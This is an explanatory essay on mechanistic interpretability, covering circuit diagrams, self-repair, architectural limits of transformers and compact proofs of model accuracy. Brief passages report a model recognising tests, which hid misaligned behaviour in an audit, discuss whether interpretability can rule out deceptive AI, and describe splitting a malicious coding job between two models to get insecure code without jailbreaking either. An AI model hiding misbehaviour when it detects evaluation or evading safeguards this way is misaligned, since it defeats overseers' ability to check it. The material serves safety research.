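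Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a reasonable alternative to the lookup-table diagram of how language models add. They started from how other models represent numbers and found components that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. They describe addition as separate calculations on these components, with the results combined at the end. The two accounts divide the computation differently, but in both, the model combines approximate size with exact remainders to produce the answer. They may be partial descriptions of one kind of mechanism, although a result from one model doesn't establish how another works.

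### How Haiku plans a rhyme

Rhyming is another task that a model could do by more than one mechanism. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could improvise until the end of the line and then choose a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could also choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise.

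The researchers found instead that Haiku planned its rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. These features received input from features for words that rhyme with "it", and they promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line. The researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word.

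The planned word also affects the words before it. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, Haiku wrote a line ending in "a lone white rabbit".

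But the 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan supplied to it, not how often it makes its own. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. Planning is a well-supported explanation of what the model did in the "rabbit" poem, but only a possible one for poems where the researchers found no such features.

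### How often graphs help, and how far they carry

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of prompts. This is their impression of how often they learned something, which they say is hard to quantify precisely, and it doesn't mean that only a quarter of the graphs are correct. Even in the successful cases, they say, their discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph gives insight, an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. Checking that picture with interventions can take longer.

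Some medical prompts gave less satisfying results. In one, a man had tiredness, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart's blood supply suddenly falls. The graph had features for both conditions, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the ones for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

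A successful explanation of one prompt sometimes applies to very different ones. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. The graph for this citation contains five features that the researchers recognised from simple addition, along with others that represent when the journal was founded. Replacing "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Replacing a feature is a stricter test than suppressing it, because the model's output has to change to a particular digit.

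A feature can keep its meaning but play a different role in another prompt. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the "4 + 5" features push the model towards saying 9. They also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and Haiku correctly answers 27. An arrow from "4 + 5" to the answer "9" would summarize a simple addition problem well but would be misleading here.

Overlap between graphs can also be much smaller than overlap between active features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. This is evidence that the languages share a mechanism,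 even though the three graphs differ in detail. Comparing features may also understate what the prompts share, because feature splitting can divide one mechanism among different features.

Similar mechanisms can recur in different models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits for several simple tasks during training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms and the types of component involved often stayed the same, even when different attention heads took over a role, though the circuits varied in size. A diagram may therefore describe a related model's general method well but misidentify the heads that carry it out. GPT-2 could still do much of the indirect object task in ways that its well-studied circuit leaves out, so the paper's claim that circuits provide complete explanations of a model's mechanisms is too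 strong.

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tested reuse more directly. They trained a small model to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its attention heads and MLP layers into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It learned to do both accurately and used the inserted addition circuits for both. This shows that training can build on an existing circuit, but not that a model trained without the inserted circuit would develop the same one.

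But a diagram may not apply to all inputs even within one task. For example, the GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people failed on sentences with three.

### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether diagrams that work for some prompts are a step towards complete understanding or about as much as anyone should expect. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that complete understanding is the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough to understand. If that were possible, they reason, a much smaller model might have been enough to produce the same behaviour.

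Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression discards unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The scrambled request for a password-stealing macro supports this, because error nodes replaced most of the explanation for that strange prompt. They also think the field's record is poor. In their account of a 2023 DeepMind study, researchers spent months finding components that helped the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla with one task, and those components did worse when the format changed slightly. They would start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect and change traits such as honesty.

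The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against a diagram of one answer, which doesn't have to account for everything in the weights. Explaining a mechanism also doesn't require starting with the smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, so researchers can look for them without treating the lower levels as more real. A "Texas" supernode, for example, is already far removed from individual weights.

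Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger can reveal many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

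Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become simpler. The indirect object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, whereas weight-sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that Gao considers roughly as complex. But that comparison is between an existing model and models trained to be readable, and the simplest circuits do things that a programmer could easily write by hand, such as closing a quotation mark. This evidence doesn't yet refute the objection that harder tasks have no short explanation. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and says that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

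Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on Gao's post, is that answering any question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Backup heads make this hard in practice. An explanation that is less than certain is partial, even if it is detailed.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field's useful results have come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". They want researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, practical tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards safer AI. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it learned too little from measuring how accurately the autoencoders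 reconstructed a network's activity. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

Nanda and colleagues' leading example of success is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. This didn't require a complete circuit. The method is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so the two positions differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious research to stop, and they accept that it might succeed with more time.

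In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models each represent one central concept, which encouraged people who want to understand neural networks fully. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B was roughly 90% of neurons. If this holds up, researchers may not need replacement models to get readable nodes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Readable neurons would make circuits easier to draw, but researchers would still have to work out how millions of them interact.

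Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, has also moved towards practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, its priorities have "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

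These investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. A circuit diagram's intermediate nodes are meant to show this, but researchers don't always need the whole diagram to find out. The team's Jacobian lens uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts partway through the computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Such a readout could reveal a "Texas" step without showing what produced it or how it led to "Austin".

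## Whether a diagram limits what the model can do

A single poem is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme. To show that a model cannot do something, researchers have to rule it out for every input in some domain *D*. If *B(x)* means that the model shows the behaviour on input *x*, the two claims are

$$\text{can: } B(x)\text{ for at least one }x\in D \qquad\quad \text{cannot: } B(x)\text{ for no }x\in D$$

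People who worry about dangerous uses of AI usually want the second kind of claim. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that people can currently discover jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training, only by trial and error. He hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

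A circuit diagram seems to offer a way to do this without trying every input, because it describes a mechanism instead of a list of cases. The argument from a diagram to an incapacity goes like this:

1. This circuit produces the behaviour on the tested inputs.
2. Nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour.
3. The circuit itself cannot produce the behaviour on the wider domain.
4. So the model cannot produce the behaviour on the wider domain.

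Most tests of circuits support the first premise, but the conclusion depends only on the second and third. Those two aren't enough to establish it, because the circuit and the rest of the network may do together what neither can do alone. The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that nothing outside the circuit can contribute at all.

### Untested inputs

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, can read a list of which object is in which box and then name the object in a given box. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list. The circuit scored 0.93 for faithfulness to the model's outputs on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The score measures how much of the model's own preference the circuit reproduces, so the low score is a failure of the circuit.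 The researchers chose tasks that their models do reasonably well, so someone who took the circuit for the model's only mechanism would be wrong to conclude that the model is bad at questions about the eighth object.

A circuit found on one variant of a task often isn't faithful on another. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

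A high score on a varied set of inputs doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers mixed addition problems with the box questions, a single circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit had probably combined two mechanisms, and the model might use another for a third kind of question.

### Backup heads and self-repair

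The second premise, that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour, is false for the best-studied circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2's three name-mover heads, but the model's preference for the right name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects of all these heads.

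Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to tell a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. A small network shows why. Its input *x* is 0 or 1, and

$$A = x, \qquad B = \max(0,\;x-A), \qquad N = \max(0,\;-x), \qquad \text{output} = A+B+N$$

In the intact network, *B* and *N* are both 0 on every input, and removing either one doesn't change the output, so a diagram of that network would leave out both. But if someone sets *A* to 0, *B* becomes equal to *x* and the output is still correct, while *N* stays at 0.

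To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much more the removal of a head matters once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the main heads} \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with them}$$

They ranked GPT-2's other heads by this score. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the known backups ranked slightly worse than chance, so the method works only if you already know which heads to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 sets of three, and each set could have its own backups. Adding the heads they found to an incomplete version of the circuit roughly halved its measured incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

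The usual search methods are also biased against alternatives. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares parts of a circuit to logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce a signal, they form an OR gate, and ablating one in an otherwise normal run has no effect. Most search methods ablate in this way, so they can't recover complete OR gates. The opposite procedure ablates everything, then restores one part at a time. It finds both heads of an OR gate but misses AND gates, which need both inputs. Circuits that do well on tests of output therefore tend to omit parts that, according to the second premise, don't exist.

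Self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an ablated one, also occurs in models other than GPT-2. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another compensated. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token.

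Some self-repair involves no backup components. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Some also comes from components that normally oppose the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on GPT-2's name task to two such heads.

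Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think opposition of this kind explains most compensation. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They varied this signal from its normal strength ($\lambda=1$) through neutral ($\lambda=0$) to its value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda=-1$), and measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the right answer. The contribution of a part *r* was close to a straight line:

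$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. In the intact model the part contributes −1, so it works against the answer. With the main signal neutralised it contributes +1 and looks like a backup, although nothing has switched on. A part that switched on only when the main signal failed would instead give a flat line and then a rise. Of the 81 later parts the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

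If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a diagram of the intact model could include many of these parts, but it would show them as obstacles to the answer, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that they could also produce the answer. The second premise fails on either account of self-repair. Nobody ablates heads in a deployed model, but an unusual prompt might leave the main heads inactive and have a similar effect. Self-repair is also a problem for developers who hope to remove a dangerous ability by deleting its circuit.

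### What the circuit itself can do

When a circuit comes from a replacement model, its limits are those of the replacement, not necessarily those of the original model. This makes the third premise less safe than it looks, even though a circuit's limits are often easier to see than the model's. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could copy the original perfectly on its training text and still compute a different function. For example, if a layer computes $|x|$ and its replacement computes $x$, the two are identical on text where $x$ is never negative. But the layer turns every negative input into a positive output, which the replacement can't do.

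Error nodes would correct the difference on a new prompt, but they make the third premise harder to defend. The diagram doesn't explain where their contents come from, so it puts no limit on what they will contribute on another prompt. The graph also leaves out inactive features, which is a larger gap. On a ten-token prompt, fewer than one in 12,000 of the features in Haiku's transcoder are active, and any of the others may matter on a different prompt.

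Circuits made of a network's own parts have the same weakness when they depend on ablation. Suppose $h_1$ is never negative in the network that outputs $h_1+h_2$. The diagram replaces $h_2$ with 10, its value on all the task's inputs, so the output seems unable to fall below 10. But on an input outside the task where $h_1$ is 7 and $h_2$ is −40, the network outputs −33.

A diagram can still be a good guide to where a model will make more mistakes. Repeating the second name made GPT-2 err more often, as expected from its circuit, but the model still ranked the right name higher on more than three-quarters of those sentences.

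### Proving that something is absent

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) accepts that tests of behaviour are unreliable but argues that interpretability has problems just as deep. Superposition and errors in current tools can hide a mechanism even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The usual reasoning for that view is that a deceptive AI could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes.

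Finding a deception circuit would show that a model can deceive, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that it can't because, as Nanda points out, researchers may have missed it. Nanda wonders whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule deception out, and doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. Nanda still recommends using interpretability alongside other imperfect methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps for it. Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, because a new way of training models, or large numbers of AI researchers, could change what is possible.

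A reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because developers could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit. They would then not have to search for the circuit. But the guarantee would apply only to the new model, which would have to work well enough to use. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement for the 18-layer model often disagrees with the original when it runs without error nodes, so it falls well short of that.

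Other replies questioned whether researchers could reach 99.9%. One reader estimated that existing explanations account for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model they cover. Another pointed out that a feature's exact numerical value may carry information that its label leaves out. Developers could then run a part they thought they understood and still get unexpected behaviour.

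### When the structure changes

A proof that a mechanism is absent would apply only to the network the researchers examined, and developers keep changing their systems. Further training changes a network's weights and can add new abilities. For example, Quirke, Neo and Barez started with a small model that already had addition circuits and taught it to subtract with further training.

Tools can give a model new abilities without changing its weights. A model that can't multiply two eight-digit numbers can still give the right answer if it has a calculator. An AI agent may also keep its plans in a file, where a researcher who examines only the network's activity won't find them. Models can also have abilities in combination that they lack individually. In 2024, Jones and colleagues used two models to produce insecure code without jailbreaking either one. They gave the stronger model the difficult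 but harmless parts of the job and the weaker model the simple, malicious parts.

Future systems may differ more radically, particularly if AI designs them or they modify themselves. Methods that work on transformers might not apply to these systems, and they might lack the structures researchers had learned to look for.

There are reasonable replies to this. The weights of a released model stay fixed until its developer updates them, and researchers can repeat their analysis after each update. They can also include whatever a tool returns in the domain, as part of the model's input. Circuits for several simple tasks kept the same general method through much of training and across models of different sizes. Researchers can also adapt interpretability methods to a new architecture with some work. They did this for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that has no explicit attention, and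 showed that its computation is equivalent to a hidden form of attention.

These replies are good reasons to keep studying structure, but they don't show that a limit on one version of a system also applies to the next. A claim that a model cannot do something has to specify the weights, tools and inputs, and researchers have to establish it again when any of them changes.

### Limits from missing paths

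Some structural limits are certain. If a graph is exact, meaning that each node's value depends only on the nodes with arrows into it, then changing node A cannot change node B unless a path leads from A to B. This is because a change in A can spread only along the arrows.

Language models have a limit of this kind built in. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain, models that generate text use causal masking, which sets a head's score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax:

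$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \text{ for } j>i$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, later positions get no weight. For example, scores of 2, 1 and minus infinity give attention weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. So in "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", nothing the model computes at "capital" can depend on "Dallas". The same is true of any position and the ones after it, whatever the text or the model's learned weights. We therefore know without an experiment that a diagram with an arrow from "Dallas" back to a feature at "capital" is wrong.

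The limit applies only to the position, not to the whole model, which can combine the two words at any position from "Dallas" onwards. It also covers only the influences in the graph. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. Some of the chip's cells had no connection to the path from input to output, yet the chip stopped working properly without them. The design relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring cells, which no wiring diagram showed. Neural networks have a milder version of this problem. Changing how many prompts a processor handles together can alter how it rounds numbers, which can slightly change the output for a prompt even when the others are unrelated to it.

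### The constraint on addition features

Ameisen and colleagues' finding that no feature can detect a sum in a single step is another exact limit, under certain conditions. Suppose that the input to a feature is an affine function of the two numbers, meaning that each number adds its own contribution to a constant:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Here $u$ and $v$ can be any functions, so it makes no difference how the network represents the separate numbers. Adding up the inputs for two pairs of problems gives

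$$h(1,4)+h(2,3) = u(1)+u(2)+v(3)+v(4)+2c = h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold $\theta$, so their sum exceeds $2\theta$. The two terms on the right have the same sum, so at least one of them exceeds $\theta$. The feature must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither adds up to 5.

This derivation assumes the attention weights are the same in all four problems. Freezing attention in an attribution graph doesn't ensure this, since each graph uses the attention weights from its own prompt. If the weights vary, the answer depends on how many heads feed the feature.

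With one head, the constraint survives. Let $P(a)$ and $Q(b)$ be the exponentials of the head's scores for the two numbers, and let *K* be the total for all other positions, which contribute an average value of *k*. If no earlier layer has combined the numbers, the feature's input is

$$h(a,b) = c + \frac{P(a)\,u(a)+Q(b)\,v(b)+K\,k}{P(a)+Q(b)+K}$$

The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it shows that $h(a,b)>\theta$ exactly when

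$$P(a)\,[u(a)+c-\theta] \;+\; Q(b)\,[v(b)+c-\theta] \;+\; K\,[k+c-\theta] \;>\; 0$$

The left side is again a term for *a* plus a term for *b* plus a constant, and the same argument applies.

With two heads, the constraint can fail. Suppose both heads attend only to the two numbers. Head 1 carries a value of 1 from the first number and 0 from the second, and head 2 does the reverse. For head 1, the exponential of the score on the first number is 1 if that number is 1 and 100 if it is 2, and the exponential of the score on the second number is 10 if that number is 3 and 1,000 if it is 4. For head 2, the exponentials are the same for the first number, but 0.1 and 10 for a second number of 3 and 4.

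| Problem | From head 1 | From head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.00 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 + 3 | 100/110 ≈ 0.91 | 0.1/100.1 ≈ 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 + 3 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 + 4 | 100/1,100 ≈ 0.09 | 10/110 ≈ 0.09 | 0.18 |

A feature with a threshold of 0.5 is active for the two problems that add up to 5 and inactive for the other two. Normalisation that varies between problems can also break the constraint. The simple derivation therefore doesn't rule out detecting every sum with one step of attention in a real model, though this doesn't show that one step could do it. Haiku's lookup-table features are good evidence of how it learned to add, but not that it couldn't have learned another way.

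### One layer and induction

To complete "A B … A" with "B", an induction head needs the output of a head in the previous layer, and a one-layer transformer has no previous layer. Its attention score from the last position to B can depend on B, B's position and the current token, but not on the token before B.

How much this matters depends on the size of the layer. The following argument is close to one that Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky published in 2024. It uses a text with *m* slots, each followed by a 0 or a 1. One slot contains A, the rest contain a filler token, and the text ends with another A. The correct next token is the digit after the first A.

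At the last position, each head adds up what it reads from the digits. These totals are the same whichever slot contains A, because nothing at a digit's position has information about the slot before it. The totals must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the *m* digits. With *h* heads, *d* numbers per head plus one for the softmax's denominator, and *p* bits per number, this requires

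$$h\,(d+1)\,p \;\ge\; m$$

A single layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480. Whatever its weights, such a layer can't answer correctly on every text with more slots than that. But those texts would have about 25,000 tokens, and GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024. The limit explains why a second layer helps, but it doesn't rule out induction by one layer on texts that fit in GPT-2.

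### Limits from fixed depth

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about what such a transformer can compute in one forward pass, the single run that produces one token. If its context length is polynomial in the input length *n* and its numbers have about $\log n$ bits, logic circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute anything it computes in that pass. These circuits have a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

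To show that a model can't do something, one needs a problem that TC⁰ circuits can't solve. The usual candidates are the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical formula. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) uses this argument for problems with a tree structure. The argument assumes that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe this, but it appears to be unproven as of early December 2026.

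Recent events are a reason for caution about such assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Hundreds of studies rely on this hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The two researchers who proposed it are helping to organise an independent review. The limit on transformers doesn't depend on this hypothesis, but it does rest on a similar unproved assumption.

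AI may also help to establish new limits. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in an OpenAI preprint from November 2026. By their analysis, the proof shows that the number of gates needed to check a list of length n for duplicates grows at least as fast as n times a positive power of log n. Specialists have not yet confirmed this part of the preprint. If the proof is correct, it will be a major result about general logic circuits, but it won't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

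Other limits on transformers, including some for models with many layers, don't rely on unproved assumptions. They resemble the induction bound and depend on the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the numerical precision. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) mentions these results but overstates another, saying that transformers provably cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) at any scale. The 2020 proof it cites applies to hard attention, in which a head reads only from the highest-scoring positions. The proof extends to softmax attention only under extra assumptions. The TC⁰ result doesn't rule out computing parity either, because majority gates can do it at a fixed depth.

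The TC⁰ limit also concerns what happens as inputs grow without bound. Real models have a maximum input length, and for any fixed length a large enough network could in principle store all the answers. The result therefore doesn't identify a specific formula that a given model must get wrong.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, removes much of the limit, because each new token comes from another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include nested formulas. But training may not find the weights that solve a given problem, even if they exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural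 Generalization* cites a 2026 proof that, under certain assumptions, such a model can learn from shorter examples to solve a problem correctly at every length only if the problem is in TC⁰.

Researchers can derive these architectural limits without looking at a trained model's weights, because the limits hold for any weights. An exact diagram of one model can reveal further limits, as did the equation for the toy transformer whose head necessarily raised the probability of "keep … in bay". A pruned diagram can't do this by itself. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings keep about one arrow in 500. Each missing arrow may be weak, but a thousand contributions of 0.001 add up to 1, and an arrow that is weak on one prompt may be strong on another. To derive a limit from a pruned diagram, researchers would have to bound the combined effect of everything left out, for every input in the domain.

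## Proving limits with the help of a circuit

Researchers have bounded the combined effect of everything a diagram leaves out, but only for very small networks, narrow sets of inputs or one layer at a time. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach that covers the widest domain. A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to guarantee something about its behaviour without running the network on every input.

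### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. There are only $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all and compare the accuracy each proof guarantees with the model's actual accuracy. On average, the models get 99.92% of inputs right.

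At the last position, the circuit's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. If the input is 41, 12, 40, 5, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so copying raises the logit for 41 the most. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

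This account leaves out some small effects. The order of the numbers slightly changes the head's attention, and the last number also affects the logits without passing through the head. When the researchers set the effect of order on attention to zero, average accuracy hardly changed. That would justify ignoring the effect in an ordinary ablation study, but a proof has to allow for it on every input.

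The theorems all have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\big[f(t,\,M(t))\big] \;\ge\; b$$

where *t* is an input drawn from the domain *D*, and *f* is 1 if the model *M* answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is therefore the model's accuracy, and *b* is the guaranteed minimum. With a different *f*, the same template could express other properties.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes the weights of any model with this architecture and calculates a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a trained model gives *b*. The record of that run makes up almost all of the proof, so the researchers measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

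### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

Mean ablation and resampling show what happens when researchers replace the unexplained parts of a model with typical values. In worst-case ablation, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, researchers instead replace each unexplained part with the most damaging value it could take in the domain. If the model still answers correctly with these values, it also answers correctly with the real ones.

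The simplest proof runs the model on every input and needs no explanation of how the model works. It takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the circuit's structure. Take one wrong answer and subtract its logit from that of the right answer. Let $w_j$ be the exponential of the head's score for position *j*, $v_j$ what copying from that position adds to the difference, and *d* what the last number adds directly. The model prefers the right answer when

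$$\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j} + d > 0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_j w_j\,(v_j+d) > 0$$

The second form has one term for each position. For the input 41, 12, 30, 5, it is $T_{41}+T_{12}+T_{30}+T_5$. For 41, 12, 12, 5 it is $T_{41}+2T_{12}+T_5$, and for 41, 30, 30, 5 it is $T_{41}+2T_{30}+T_5$. The first sum is the average of the other two, so if the model is right on both simpler inputs, it must also be right on the mixed one. So the proof only needs to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, assuming the worst-case order. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input.

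A still shorter proof relies on the finding that the head attends little to numbers far below the largest. The proof assumes that all of these numbers add the worst possible value to the logits, instead of looking up what each would add. It treats the direct effect of the last number in a similar way.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | about $2^{47}$ |
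| Use the circuit's structure | 0.953 | about $2^{25}$ |
| Also use what the head attends to | 0.702 | about $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without a correction for linked quantities | 0.349 | about $2^{21}$ |

The correction in the last row matters because two parts of a calculation can depend on the same number. Suppose they equal 0 and 10 when that number is 1, and 10 and 0 when it is 2. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. The researchers remove much of this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before finding the minimum.

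A guarantee of 0.702 means the model is proven to give the right answer on about 70% of inputs. It may also be right on the other 30%, but the proof doesn't establish whether it is. Ablation tests can't support this kind of guarantee.

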